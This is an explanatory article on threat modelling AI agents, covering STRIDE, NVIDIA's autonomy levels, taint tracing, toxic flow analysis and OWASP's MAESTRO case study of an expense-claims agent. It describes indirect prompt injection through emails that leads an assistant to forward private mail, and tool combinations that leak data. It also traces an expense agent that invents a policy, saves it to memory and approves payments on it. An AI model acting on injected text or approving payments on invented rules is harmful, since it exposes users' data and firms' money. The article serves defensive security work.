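# Threat modelling AI agents: unpredictable components, prompt injection, excessive agency and supply-chain compromise

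## AI agents and the limits of ordinary threat modelling

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools, often over many steps. Companies use agents to answer customers, repair code, check invoices and manage mail. Security teams use threat modelling to work out what could go wrong with a system and what to do about it, ideally before the system goes live. The method predates AI agents and was developed for programs whose possible actions an engineer could work out by reading the code carefully. An agent's code determines only part of what it does, because the language model determines the rest while the system runs.

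### A simple email assistant

Suppose a company gives an employee an AI assistant for her email, and she asks it to summarise what came in overnight and answer anything routine. The model can only read and produce text, so an ordinary program opens the mailbox. The program puts the developer's standing instructions, the employee's request and the new messages into the context window, which is all the text the model reads at one time. The model then produces either a final answer or a request to use a tool, which is a function or outside service that can, for example, search the inbox or send a message. If the model requests a tool, the program runs it, adds the result to the context window and calls the model again, repeating this until the model produces a final answer.

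The context window also receives text that the employee did not type. Memory keeps information between sessions, such as a note that she writes formally to clients. Retrieval adds text from other sources. For example, before the model answers a question about a contract, the program searches old mail and shared documents and copies passages that seem relevant into the context window.

The tools don't have to come from the firm that wrote the assistant. Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released as open source in November 2024. An MCP server is a program that offers tools or data to agents through this protocol. Anthropic's *What is Model Context Protocol?* (2025) compares the standard to USB-C, one plug for many devices, and gives reading an email thread and sending a reply as a typical use.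 Anyone can build a server, and thousands of community-built ones already existed when Anthropic published that explanation, so a stranger may have written the function that sends the employee's mail.

### Four questions and a diagram

The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?* defines the practice as analysing representations of a system for security and privacy concerns. It has teams ask four questions: what they are building, what could go wrong, how they will respond, and whether they did the job well enough. Shostack (2024), who wrote the manifesto with fourteen other practitioners, writes in *Understanding the Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* that these questions organise most modern work in the field.

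Teams usually answer the opening question with a data flow diagram. It shows processes (running programs), data stores and the data flows between them. It also shows the people and outside services at the edges, which *Threat Modeling*, by Hernan, Lambert and colleagues, calls interactors. For the email assistant, the interactors are the employee and everyone who can send her a message. The mailbox, the memory and the shared documents are data stores. Dotted lines mark trust boundaries, where data or requests pass between parts that the team trusts to different degrees. One boundary separates the public internet from the mailbox, and another separates the assistant from an MCP server that somebody else operates. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* advises teams to treat data that crosses a boundary as potentially untrusted, and to validate or block it.

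The best-known aid for working out what can go wrong is STRIDE, a Microsoft checklist named for the initials of six kinds of threat. Hernan and colleagues pair each kind with the security property it violates.

| Threat | Property at stake | An instance in the email assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | A stranger writes in the name of the company's accountant |
| Tampering | Integrity | Someone alters the notes in the assistant's memory |
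| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | The employee denies having approved a message, and no log settles the matter |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | A reply carries client data to an outsider |
| Denial of service | Availability | A flood of long messages exhausts the assistant's capacity |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | An outside sender gains the use of the assistant's tools |

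Analysts go through the diagram element by element. They check processes for all six threats, stores and flows for tampering, disclosure and denial of service, and interactors for spoofing and repudiation. They plan a remedy for each threat they find and repeat the exercise until they consider the remaining threats acceptable. Hernan and colleagues acknowledged that this proves nothing about the system as a whole. Parts that are safe alone can be unsafe together, because connecting two systems often breaks an assumption that one of them relied on. This caveat matters more for agents, because their purpose is to connect systems.

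### Which assumptions fail

In February 2026, Microsoft explained on its security blog why teams should not treat an AI model as an ordinary process, even though it looks like one on a threat model diagram. Ordinary threat modelling assumes known code paths, predictable inputs and outputs, and fairly stable ways of failing. Microsoft named three characteristics of AI systems that undermine these assumptions.

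The first is nondeterminism, which means the same input can produce different outputs on different runs. A hundred clean tests of the email assistant show that it usually behaves well, but they don't rule out rare failures. Security teams have long ranked risks by multiplying impact by likelihood, which makes rare disasters look small. A behaviour that occurs once in a million interactions may still occur thousands of times a day in a global service, so Microsoft would set priority by impact alone and use likelihood to choose the kind of response. That argument assumes billions of interactions a day, far more than an assistant in one company will handle. Hernan and colleagues' article gives a better reason for small systems to take rare flaws seriously. Even a flaw with a one-in-a-billion chance of appearing by accident matters, because an attacker will arrange the conditions that trigger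 it.

The next characteristic Microsoft lists is a bias towards following instructions. Developers train models to be helpful and compliant, and the context window mixes the developer's instructions with whatever else the program puts there. An ordinary mail program displays a stranger's message without acting on any instructions in it, whereas a model's next step depends on all the text in its context window, including that message.

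*Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that prompt injection can't be fixed the way SQL injection can, though security engineers are tempted to treat them as the same problem. In SQL injection, attackers type database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Developers prevent this by sending commands and values separately, so that the database engine never treats a value as a command. David C's reason is that a language model has no separate channels to enforce, because it predicts the next token (a word or fragment of one) from all the text so far. Training a model to favour its developer's instructions, or marking outside text as data, makes an attack less likely to succeed, but he thinks it quite possible that nothing will ever remove the problem entirely.

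The last of the three is expansion through tools and memory. An agent can call other services, store information and start further processes by itself, so one failure can spread. If the email assistant misreads a message and saves the mistake to memory, the error affects its replies for weeks. Microsoft reports that many teams see AI systems fail between components more often than at the obvious boundaries, and it wants them to treat prompt assembly as a security boundary in its own right. A useful diagram of the assistant would therefore show what is inside the circle marked "assistant". Microsoft's *Complete AI threat modeling*, a shorter guide for engineers, recommends mapping how the system constructs prompts, where memory and outside data enter, which tools it can invoke and where a person must give approval.

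Microsoft overstates one difference between traditional threat modelling and threat modelling for AI. In its February post, it says the traditional approach assumes teams can mitigate risks completely, but Hernan and colleagues, describing Microsoft's own method, expected some threats to remain. With an agent, the amount of remaining risk changes, and so does its location. Part of it now lies in the component that chooses the actions, so the sensible aim becomes limiting the blast radius, which is the most damage that can follow when one component fails or someone else takes control of it.

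STRIDE is still useful. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) builds on a full STRIDE analysis of a healthcare assistant, which identified threats at eight security boundaries. Some were conventional, such as stolen credentials, while others were attacks on the machine-learning model itself or manipulation through conversation. STRIDE supplied the procedure, but the analysts had to draw much of their knowledge of what to look for from MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, and the Top 10 for LLM applications by OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security.

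Threat modelling methods adapted for AI also have gaps. In *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tried three of them on a German company's system that resembles the email assistant. It reads customers' messages and attachments and writes market reports, and it has 27 data flows and ten processes, three of which use a language model. The methods found different threats and gave limited support on supply chains and on risks that arise from how people use the system. The study covers only one system and does not test its assumption that plain STRIDE is inadequate. Still, a team that relies on one existing method is likely to miss some threats.

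### Unpredictable regions

An unpredictable region is a part of an agent system that is hard to analyse in this way because the team cannot fully list, test or explain its behaviour in advance. Such a region is also "epistemically limited", a phrase that describes the team's knowledge and is not an established category in security standards. A region can be unpredictable for three different reasons, which call for different remedies.

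One difficulty is the number of possible action sequences. *Accountable partial understanding* (Dykstra, 2026) describes the move to agents as a change from software that executes to software that acts. An agent may receive a goal instead of a procedure, split the goal into smaller tasks, choose among tools and revise its plan as it works. If the email assistant has five tools and takes ten steps, there are 5¹⁰ possible sequences of tool calls, nearly ten million, without counting variations in the wording of messages. Cutting the tools to two reduces the number to 1,024.

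Opacity is a separate problem because it remains even after the team has observed the behaviour. When an ordinary program surprises its operators, they can trace the path from input through code to output. A model computes its output by arithmetic on an enormous set of learned numbers, so operators have no comparable path to follow. Asking the model for its reasons does not resolve this. Dykstra warns that a fluent explanation may be incomplete, or an after-the-fact account that does not match how the model produced the output.

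Finally, the team cannot inspect some outside components. The MCP server that sends the mail may consist of twenty lines of predictable code, but the employee's company cannot read them if the server runs on someone else's machine. This problem predates agents. Microsoft tells teams to challenge the assumption that their open-source dependencies contain no malicious code. Access to the source code would let the team see how such a component works, but a model remains opaque even when the team can download all its parameters.

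Dykstra takes seriously the objection that colleagues are unpredictable too, yet companies let them answer mail. He replies that delegation to people rests on arrangements that agents lack: a colleague bears responsibility, works at a pace that reviewers can follow, and often admits to being unsure. Outsiders can also mislead a colleague, but it takes effort, and firms train their staff against it. Anyone who can put text in front of an agent can influence how it interprets a situation.

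### Three exposures

Prompt injection is input that makes a model act against its developer's or user's intentions. It is indirect when it arrives in content the agent reads, so a stranger can attempt it on the email assistant just by emailing the employee. OWASP kept prompt injection at the top of its 2026 list, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*.

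Excessive agency means an agent has more functions, permissions or independence than its task needs, so a wrong output can become a harmful action. That output may come from an attacker or from an ordinary mistake by the model. In the example from OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, a developer wants an assistant to summarise mail and picks an extension that can also send it.

Supply-chain compromise is harm that enters through a model, package, tool, extension or data source obtained from someone else. If the publisher of the mail-sending server puts harmful code into an update, the assistant can do what the employee asked and still damage her company.

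### Least privilege and the confused deputy

Least privilege, a principle that the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out in 1975, limits the damage in all three cases. It means giving a component only the access its current task requires. For example, an assistant that only summarises gets permission to read but not to send or delete.

The principle is harder to apply when a program works for several parties at once. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) recounts a "nearly true" story about a compiler on a shared commercial computer. The operators had allowed the compiler to write files in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing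 records.

Hardy could not find a faulty line in the compiler. Its code had been correct until the operators gave it the extra permission. After that, it had authority from both the user and the operators, and no way to indicate which it was using. The term "confused deputy" now means a trusted program that someone tricks into misusing its authority. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and grants access to it. Under this scheme, the compiler would write debugging output only with a token the user had supplied, and no user had one for the billing file.

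*LLM agents security duality* (2026) treats the agent as a deputy that uses its user's privileges, so a small deviation in its instructions can lead to a large action. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines a confused deputy attack formally. Let R be the set of permitted pairs of party and resource. The attack occurs when the agent opens a resource because (agent, resource) is in R, even though (user, resource) is not. For example, an employee who is not allowed to see the salary database asks an agent for everyone's salary, and the agent fetches the figures because it has access for administrative work. The remedy is for the agent to act with the employee's permissions instead of its own.

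That remedy does not protect the email assistant. The employee may read all her mail and send whatever she likes, so when a stranger's message gets the assistant to forward her correspondence, every check against her permissions passes. David C concludes that a language model is an "inherently confusable deputy" and recommends a stricter rule, which emerged from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under this rule, when a model processes text from some party, its privileges drop to those of that party. Enforcing the rule requires tracking where text came from, as taint tracing does when it marks data from untrusted sources and restricts what the system may do with anything derived from it. But after reading a message from an unknown customer, the assistant could no longer search the employee's files for the answer or send the reply unaided, and she installed it largely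 to do those two things.

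## NVIDIA's autonomy levels: how many behaviours can be listed in advance

A team can count the routes that data may take through its system, even though it can't measure how opaque a model is. NVIDIA's *Agentic Autonomy Levels and Security*, published in February 2025, bases a four-level scale on this idea. According to the paper, an attacker needs a way to get text into the system and something harmful that the text can set off. An analyst who can list every route between the two can check each one. The levels rank systems by how feasible it is to make that list.

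### The four levels

At level 0, each request leads to one call to one model, so there is a single path, known in advance. The employee pastes a message into a box and gets a summary back.

A level 1 system makes several calls in a fixed order, whatever the input or the models' output. For example, a program might fetch the overnight mail every morning, have one model summarise it, have another translate the summary, and then save the result. The developer still knows the complete flow of data before the program runs.

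At Level 2, a model makes some choices, but only at points the developer has fixed. For example, it might sort each message as an invoice, a complaint or a newsletter, and the program then runs the branch written for that type. The analyst can't know in advance which branch a given message will take, but can list every possible path because the diagram contains no loops.

At level 3, the model decides whether, when and how to use its tools, revises its plan as it goes and chooses when to stop. The email assistant is at this level because its program calls the model again after every tool result. According to NVIDIA's *From Assistant to Adversary* (2025), so are most computer-use agents, which operate a machine with the signed-in user's permissions. Because the model is called in a loop, the number of possible paths grows exponentially with the number of steps and has no theoretical limit,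 so listing them all is impractical.

### An illustration with five tools

The table extends the earlier example of an assistant with five tools. Its figures are invented for illustration and are based on an analyst taking one minute to review each path.

| Design | Calculation | Paths | Time to review them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sequence | no choices | 1 | 1 minute |
| Two successive choices | 5 × 5 | 25 | 25 minutes |
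| Ten free choices | 5¹⁰ | 9,765,625 | about 18.6 years without a break |

The last row counts only sequences of exactly ten steps. If the agent may stop after any number of steps from one to ten, the total rises to 12,207,030. Limiting the agent to four steps reduces the total to at most 780, but four steps may not be enough to find a message, look up a contract, check a date, write a reply and file the result.

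### Taint tracing

Security teams often need to know only whether untrusted data could have influenced the agent's next action, rather than every path the agent could take. Taint tracing is a way to find out. In NVIDIA's version, once untrusted data has entered a run, the program either blocks sensitive tools or requires a person to authorise them again. NVIDIA counts a tool as potentially sensitive if it acts on a user's behalf with the user's authority, such as by making a purchase or sending an email, or if it changes something physical.

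The idea comes from information-flow control, a field that *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) traces back to the 1970s. Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft adapted it to agents in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025). They label every piece of data T for trusted or U for untrusted, and anything made from several pieces is U if at least one of them is U. A model draws on its whole context window, so one untrusted item there makes its next output untrusted too.

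1. The developer's instructions and the employee's request enter the context window with the label T.
2. The model asks to search the inbox. Everything it has read is T, so its request is T and the program runs the search.
3. The search returns a message from a stranger. The program labels it U and adds it to the context window.
4. The model asks to send a reply. It has now read something labelled U, so this request is U.
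5. The program checks the request against a rule that only T requests may trigger consequential actions. It refuses to send the reply, or asks the employee first.

The reply would get the label U even if the stranger had only proposed lunch and the model had ignored it. Costa and colleagues accept this because the program cannot follow labels precisely through a model. Cai, Wen and Tang (2026) explain in *Ghost in the Agent* that ordinary taint trackers follow values from one memory location to another, whereas a model may paraphrase a text until none of its words remain. A text can also influence which tool the model picks without appearing in the request, or stay in the agent's memory for days before it has any effect.

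Cai and colleagues built a tool that reconstructs such influence from an agent's logs. On their own benchmark of 400 scenarios, it found 93.5 per cent of the flows from untrusted sources to sensitive tools, and 92.1 per cent of the flows it reported were real. It runs after the agent has finished, so it is more useful for investigating an incident than for stopping one.

### How loops spread the taint

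At levels 1 and 2, an analyst can do most of this on paper before launch. She finds each point where outside text enters the diagram and follows the arrows forward, treating only what lies downstream as untrusted.

Reordering the steps is sometimes enough to protect a task from outside text. For example, a level 1 workflow might have a model read a customer's message and then, in the same context window, draw up the day's payment list from internal records. If the developer has the model draw up the list first, it finishes before reading any outside text. At level 2, some branches may never process outside text, so the analyst can concentrate on those that do.

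In a loop, any tool can run after any other. Once the email assistant has read a stranger's message, its text stays in the context window for every later decision, including which tool to call next and what to save to memory. Nearly the whole system is then downstream of that message, so the diagram no longer helps the analyst rule anything out.

NVIDIA calls taint tracing almost intractable in the general case at level 3, yet recommends it for that level. The advice makes sense if the tracing happens while the agent runs. Nobody can predict before launch which tools the agent will call after an untrusted message, but a running program can easily set a flag when the message arrives and check it before each sensitive action.

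Requiring approval once an assistant is tainted makes it less useful, as does the rule that drops a model's privileges. An assistant that starts by reading the overnight mail is tainted almost at once, and every reply it proposes needs approval. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) calls this over-tainting and reports that existing ways of tracking taint add substantial running time. Some newer designs, such as CaMeL, reduce over-tainting by enforcing data-flow rules in code.

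### The recommended controls

NVIDIA matches its controls to the levels, though it notes that a system without sensitive tools may not need them all.

| Level | Paths | Recommended controls |
|---|---|---|
| 0: single model call | Known | Ordinary security for a programming interface |
| 1: fixed sequence | Known | Trace data flows by hand and order the steps so that untrusted data never enters a sensitive tool |
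| 2: fixed decision points | Can be listed | List the flows, isolate or sanitise untrusted data, consider human approval for sensitive actions |
| 3: free choice in a loop | Cannot practically be listed | Trace taint, always sanitise potentially untrusted data, consider human approval for sensitive actions |

Sanitising means cleaning outside text so that it can't do harm. A developer can do this reliably for a database, but David C argues that language models have no boundary between instructions and data, which suggests that no filter will catch everything. Level 3 systems would therefore have to rely on taint tracing and approval.

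In *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, NVIDIA's red team, which attacks AI systems to find their flaws, warns that people who must repeatedly approve actions may start to approve them without looking. An over-tainted email assistant would produce such repeated requests. For coding agents, the red team therefore recommends that the operating system block unapproved network connections and writes outside the agent's working folder. These limits hold whichever path the agent takes, so nobody has to list the paths in advance.

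### Does more autonomy mean more risk?

NVIDIA says that a higher level doesn't in itself mean a higher risk. Its levels measure how hard a system is to predict, while the risk comes mostly from the system's tools. NVIDIA contrasts its levels with a scale that combines the two, which Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, uses for its agent library.

An agent might search public websites in a loop and write a market summary, with no private data and no ability to send messages or run code. It is a level 3 system and everything in it is tainted, yet an attacker who takes it over gains little more than a false summary. NVIDIA adds the condition that someone must validate the output before using it. If a purchasing program orders stock based on the summary, that program is a sensitive tool, even if it isn't in the agent's list of tools.

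A fixed workflow might read each incoming invoice, have a model extract the amount and bank details, and pay it. This workflow has one path, so it is at level 1, but it is far more dangerous than the market researcher because anyone who can send an invoice can influence where the money goes. Because the path is fixed, the developer can see the problem and take the bank details from the company's supplier records instead. The amount would still come from the invoice, so large payments would need a separate check.

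Both cases support NVIDIA, but they change the tools and the autonomy together. When the tools stay the same, autonomy does matter. The invoice workflow pays once per invoice, at the step where the developer put the payment. An agent with the same payment tool in a loop could pay at any moment and more than once, even without an attacker. Costa and colleagues point out that models misread users' intentions and make unnecessary tool calls even when all the data is trusted. In *From Assistant to Adversary*, NVIDIA advises restricting autonomy as far as possible and preferring predefined workflows.

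Other frameworks treat autonomy as part of the risk from the start. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses a five-level scale based on the user's role, from an operator who directs every action to an observer who can only watch, and requires stricter governance as that role shrinks. ARC and NVIDIA's framework conflict less than they seem to, because their scales measure different things. An email assistant that loops freely but asks before every action is at NVIDIA's top level, even though its user keeps a good deal of control.

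The red team's later experience mostly supports the emphasis on tools. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* reports that the exploitable agents the team assessed over six months had the same failures whatever the framework: tools that allowed arbitrary code to run, unrestricted network connections, passwords and keys in plain text, and no control over who could use the agent. The last of these is not a property of any tool, and the company gives no counts. In the summer of 2026, NVIDIA's *Where Security Fits in an AI Agent Stack* set out another four-step scale, which grades agents by the authority they hold, the damage they could do and the likelihood of hostile behaviour, but not by the structure of their paths.

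### Toxic flow analysis

Whether a tool is sensitive can depend on what else the agent can access. A tool that fetches web pages does little harm when the market researcher uses it. If that agent can also read client files, it could use the same tool to send their contents out in a web request.

Toxic flow analysis looks for such combinations. Invariant Labs (2025) introduced it in July 2025, a month after the security company Snyk announced its purchase of the firm. Snyk Labs' *Unmasking the Toxic Flow Analysis* (2025) describes two steps. The software first graphs the sequences in which an agent might use its tools, recording how far each tool can be trusted, how sensitive its data is and whether it can send data out. It then searches the graph for sequences that would breach security and scores them.

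Invariant Labs' *Issue Code Reference* defines two kinds of toxic flow. A data leak requires a tool that brings in untrusted content, a tool that reads private data and a tool that can pass information to an outsider. A destructive flow requires only untrusted content and a tool with irreversible effects, such as one that deletes files or sends money. One tool can fill several roles. The email assistant's inbox search brings in both strangers' text and private correspondence, so adding the send function makes a data leak possible with just two tools.

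The method avoids the explosion of paths because a free agent can use its tools in any order, so the analyst can ignore order and repetition. Five tools make only 2⁵ = 32 different sets, including the empty one, however many steps the agent takes. Because the result depends on the set, Snyk's *Understanding Toxic Flows in MCP and the Hidden Risk of AI-Native Systems* recommends that teams repeat the analysis as they add tools. One general-purpose web client may complete a flow that lacked only a way to send data out.

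Zha, Li and colleagues (2026) confirm in *Agent Smith in Action* that harmless-looking tools can be dangerous together. They ran their own analyser over the code of 10,121 MCP servers. It produced 27,123 reports of possible flaws, of which 8,422 involved a chain of tools. In a sample of 100 servers, they tested all 20 chain reports by hand and reproduced 19. When they used only the last tool in each of those 19 chains, the harmful effect never appeared, so reviewing that tool alone would probably have missed the problem.

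The 19 chains came from only nine servers, and the totals for the full collection count unconfirmed reports. The study also covers only chains of up to four tools within one server, so it would miss a leak that starts in a mail server and leaves through another publisher's web server. Any employee can create that combination by installing both.

Zha and colleagues read source code partly because developers' descriptions of their tools often omit behaviour that matters for security. Snyk's current scanner, Agent Scan, instead collects the names and descriptions of the tools on a user's machine and sends them to Snyk for analysis, so a vague or dishonest description could hide a toxic flow. In *Toxic flow analysis for AI* (2025), the consultancy Thoughtworks judged the technique promising but still in its early stages.

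The email assistant will also trigger a warning for as long as it can both read and send mail, so the employee's company has to decide whether to limit the recipients, require approval or accept the risk.

NVIDIA and Snyk both sell products that address the problems they describe. In July 2026, NVIDIA's *Managing the Risk of Autonomous AI Agents During Mid-Workflow Failures* used the autonomy levels to promote its Enterprise AI Factory. Snyk's scanner requires a Snyk account. A team can apply the levels and the toxic-flow definitions, and check the arithmetic for itself, without buying anything. Claims about how well the products work deserve more caution. Invariant Labs called its method the first principled approach to reducing the attack surface of AI applications, but gave no rates for false alarms or missed flows in its announcement.

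### Errors on a known path

Counting paths does not measure whether the model does its work correctly. A level 0 system can report that a client accepted an offer when she declined it. The company may then lose the client, even though the path was known, nobody attacked the system and no tool was involved. NVIDIA's sandboxing guidance explicitly excludes inaccurate output from its scope and treats it as the user's responsibility.

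A path also records only which tools ran and leaves out what the model told them to do. A reply to the right client and a reply that sends her contract to a competitor count as the same path, so each of the 25 paths in the illustration covers an enormous number of possible messages. The number of paths also stays the same when the operator of an outside MCP server replaces its code with something harmful. An analyst is more likely to notice that threat by going through the system layer by layer, as OWASP did with an agent that handles expense claims.

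## OWASP's worked threat model of an expense-claims agent

The expense-claims agent is an invented example. *Case Studies*, a chapter of an online playbook for the MAESTRO threat modelling framework, presents it as a plausible scenario based on common system designs and known kinds of attack. The example gives no evidence of how often such failures happen, but it lets a reader follow a threat model from the first diagram to the choice of controls.

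### The taxonomy and the guide

OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025) is a numbered taxonomy of threats to agents, with remedies for each. OWASP published the first version on 17 February 2025 as the first in a series from its Agentic Security Initiative. That version listed 15 threats, including memory poisoning, tool misuse and overloading human reviewers. OWASP's *Multi-Agentic system Threat Modeling Guide v1.0* (2025), published on 23 April, applies the taxonomy to systems in which several agents work together. The expense agent is one of the guide's three case studies, although it works alone.

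A team identifies the relevant threats by answering six questions from the taxonomy: whether the agent works out its own steps, relies on stored memory, acts through tools, depends on authentication, needs human involvement, and interacts with other agents. For the expense agent, the answer is yes to all but the last, so the team can rule out only the threats specific to groups of agents.

In December 2025, OWASP released version 1.1 of the taxonomy together with its Top 10 for Agentic Applications, a shorter list of the most serious risks. Version 1.1 adds two threats, supply-chain compromise and abuse of the protocols that connect agents. *Threat modeling agentic AI* (Schneider, 2026) describes an OWASP document from May 2026 that matches the Top 10 to AIUC-1, a standard that auditors use to certify agents. A second version of OWASP's *Securing Agentic Applications* came out in November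 2026.

A finding recorded only as "T17" is ambiguous. T17 is supply-chain compromise in version 1.1, but in the playbook it is semantic drift, in which a search keeps returning an outdated policy. MAESTRO's *Threat Taxonomy* warns that the playbook's numbers from T16 upwards are not OWASP's.

### From claim to payment

An employee submits a claim with a description and a receipt. The agent extracts the details, checks them against company policy and approves or rejects the claim. Approval triggers payment, and claims below a certain amount need no human approval first. A human reviewer checks a sample of the decisions. In the playbook's version, company policy requires a receipt for anything over $25.

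The agent retrieves the policy from a vector database, which stores each passage as a list of numbers representing its meaning. A search returns the passages whose numbers are closest to those of the query. According to *Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling*, a summary of the guide by the consultancy Elevate, such databases hold policies, documentation and historical examples.

The data flow has seven steps:

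1. The employee sends the claim and receipt, and the claims system stores them. This is ordinary code.
2. The model reads both and extracts the date, the amount and the type of expense. This is an unpredictable region.
3. The program searches the database and adds the passages it finds to the context window. The search is ordinary code, but its results are hard to foresee because a change of wording can bring back different passages.
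4. The model compares the claim with those passages and requests approval, rejection or human review. This is an unpredictable region.
5. The program runs the requested tool. To pay a claim, the tool signs in to the finance system with a service account, a login that belongs to software instead of a person. This is ordinary code.
6. The program logs the decision and shows a sample to the reviewer. This is ordinary code, followed by human judgement.
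7. The program saves the model's working notes, which a later search at step 3 can return. The code is ordinary, but the text it stores comes from an unpredictable region.

One trust boundary lies at step 1, because claimants write the text and gain from its approval. Another separates the agent from the finance system at step 5. A third lies at step 6, where the reviewer must rely on the agent's record of its own decisions. A fourth lies at step 7, where the model's notes enter a store that is used at step 3 as a source of company policy. This last boundary is easy to miss, and a diagram that shows the database as a single box hides it.

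### MAESTRO's seven layers

Huang (2025), in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, introduced MAESTRO (Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk and Outcome). Huang considered STRIDE a good starting point but wanted a method that also covers attacks on machine learning, unpredictable decisions and interactions between agents. A team using MAESTRO looks for threats in each of seven layers and then for threats that pass through several layers. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, has since officially adopted the framework.

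| Layer | Parts of the expense agent | A threat to them |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundation model | The language model | Two identical claims get different decisions |
| 2. Data operations | The policy database and saved notes | The search returns a policy that the company has replaced |
| 3. Agent frameworks | The program that runs the steps, and its tools | The agent approves a claim without validating it |
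| 4. Deployment infrastructure | Servers, networks and storage | A developer leaves the service account's credentials in a code repository |
| 5. Evaluation and observability | Logs and the reviewer's screen | Someone deletes the log entries for fraudulent approvals and leaves the rest |
| 6. Security and compliance | Logins, permissions and the software that applies spending limits | A new employee gets too high a limit |
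| 7. Agent ecosystem | Employees, the finance system and outside services | An attack on the payment service stops the workflow |

Layer 6 applies across all the other layers. According to the MAESTRO playbook, even a single agent needs every layer, since it has a model, data, servers and logs. MAESTRO's *Overview* describes the method as excessive for a single model call without tools, memory or autonomy.

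Analysts don't always agree on where a component belongs. The process chapter of the MAESTRO playbook puts the reviewer's screen in layer 5, while Elevate puts human oversight in layer 7. Huang listed the misuse of tools under layer 7, but the playbook puts tools in layer 3. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a study of a payment protocol for agents, had to set its own rules. It assigns a threat to layer 1 only if the threat depends on the model's behaviour, and places changes to tool descriptions in layer 2, 3 or 7 depending on the object affected. Such differences would distort a count of threats per layer, but they do little harm when a team uses the layers only to remind itself where to look.

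### A rule that the model made up

According to the playbook, the most dangerous pattern in this system begins with an ordinary model error and needs no attacker. MAESTRO's *Cross-Layer Threat Scenarios* traces it through three layers. While handling a claim, the model generates a false statement that expenses under $1,000 need no receipt and qualify for automatic approval, citing a section of the policy. The program saves the statement among the model's notes. A later search about receipts returns it because its meaning is close to the query. When an employee claims $950 without a receipt, the agent treats the claim as compliant and pays it.

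A team that reviews each layer separately can easily miss this. At layer 1 it lists invented statements as a general risk but does not trace where the text goes next. At layer 2 it protects the database from outsiders, but the false entry comes from the company's own model. At layer 3 it finds that the approval tool works as designed. The human reviewer at layer 5 may see the decision without realising that the rule behind it is false.

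Testing may not reveal the problem either. In the playbook's example, the model might state the correct policy 99 times and invent one the next time. If each claim independently has a 1 per cent chance of producing an invented policy, a test of 100 claims has a 37 per cent chance of missing the problem (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). Over 500 real claims, the chance of at least one invented policy is over 99 per cent.

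A single invented rule can do lasting damage because the program saves it. Suppose the rule lets through 20 claims of $950 each, costing the company $19,000. A reviewer who sees a random 5 per cent of decisions has a 36 per cent chance of seeing none of them (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36).

The company can interrupt the chain at step 7 by keeping the model's notes out of the policy database, so that the search returns only documents the finance department has approved. OWASP likewise recommends recording the source of each memory update and letting only trusted sources add to long-term memory. The *Case Studies* chapter describes the middle of the chain differently, with the search returning content that only appears to support the invented rule. This could happen even if the database held only approved documents.

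A check at step 5 covers both versions. The approval tool can refuse any claim over $25 without a receipt, whatever the model outputs. Some risk remains because simple code can confirm that a claim includes a file, but not that the file is a genuine receipt for that expense or that a dinner had a business purpose.

OWASP's taxonomy includes a separate threat model of an expense agent, which omits this chain. Each of the model's nine threats involves an attacker or a compromised agent. Elsewhere, the taxonomy covers invented information that spreads through a system, but it leaves most retrieval risks to OWASP's list for language-model applications. A company that copied the nine threats into its own threat model would have no entry for a false rule that nobody planted.

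### Controls for code and controls for the model

Three more threats from the playbook call for different kinds of control.

| Threat | Layer | Route to harm | Control | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skipped validation | 3 | The framework lets the agent go straight from reading a claim to approving it | The approval tool refuses claims that have no validation record | The validation itself may be wrong |
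| Misleading description | 2 | A claimant words an expense so that the search returns lenient policy passages | Code applies a limit to each type of expense, and larger claims wait for a person | The model may assign the wrong type to a small claim |
| Exposed service account | 4 | Someone finds the credentials and uses the finance system directly | The company keeps credentials out of code, replaces them regularly and caps what the account can pay | An intruder can spend up to the cap before anyone notices |

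Skipped validation is a flaw in ordinary code, even if the model's choice triggers it. Developers can enforce the order of the steps and test that every route to payment includes validation. Enforcing the order would also move the agent down NVIDIA's scale, since the model would choose only at fixed points. The exposed account is a more conventional problem. Anyone with the credentials can make payments without going through the model, so a better model wouldn't help.

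The misleading description works through steps 3 and 4. Blocking phrases from past frauds is not enough, because nobody can list every wording that would succeed. A limit in code restricts the loss whatever the claimant writes. The playbook's general rule is that preventive controls must sit outside the model, because a control that depends on the model's compliance is unreliable. Writing for the Cloud Security Alliance in 2026, Huang drew a similar distinction between two groups of incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. The first group were operational failures that competent infrastructure work would have prevented. The second came from the way agents pursued their goals, and infrastructure could only contain the damage.

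Some of OWASP's remedies fit this rule poorly. For example, the taxonomy recommends a second model to audit the first as a defence against manipulated goals. The second model may catch errors, but it is also unpredictable, and the same deceptive text may mislead it.

Attackers can also exploit human review. In OWASP's version of the expense agent, an attacker triggers thousands of low-priority approval requests, and tired reviewers approve a large fraudulent payment among them. OWASP therefore recommends automating low-risk approvals and reserving human review for high-impact decisions. The company can use ordinary code to sort claims by the amount and payee in the payment order. If the model sorted them, an attacker who misled it could also keep a fraudulent claim from reaching the reviewers.

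### Ranking risks by impact

The company can't fix everything at once, so it has to rank the threats. Under Huang's principles for MAESTRO, it would rank them by likelihood and impact. Microsoft objects to multiplying the two because unlikely failures still happen often at scale. Across a billion interactions a day, for example, a one-in-a-million failure happens about 1,000 times.

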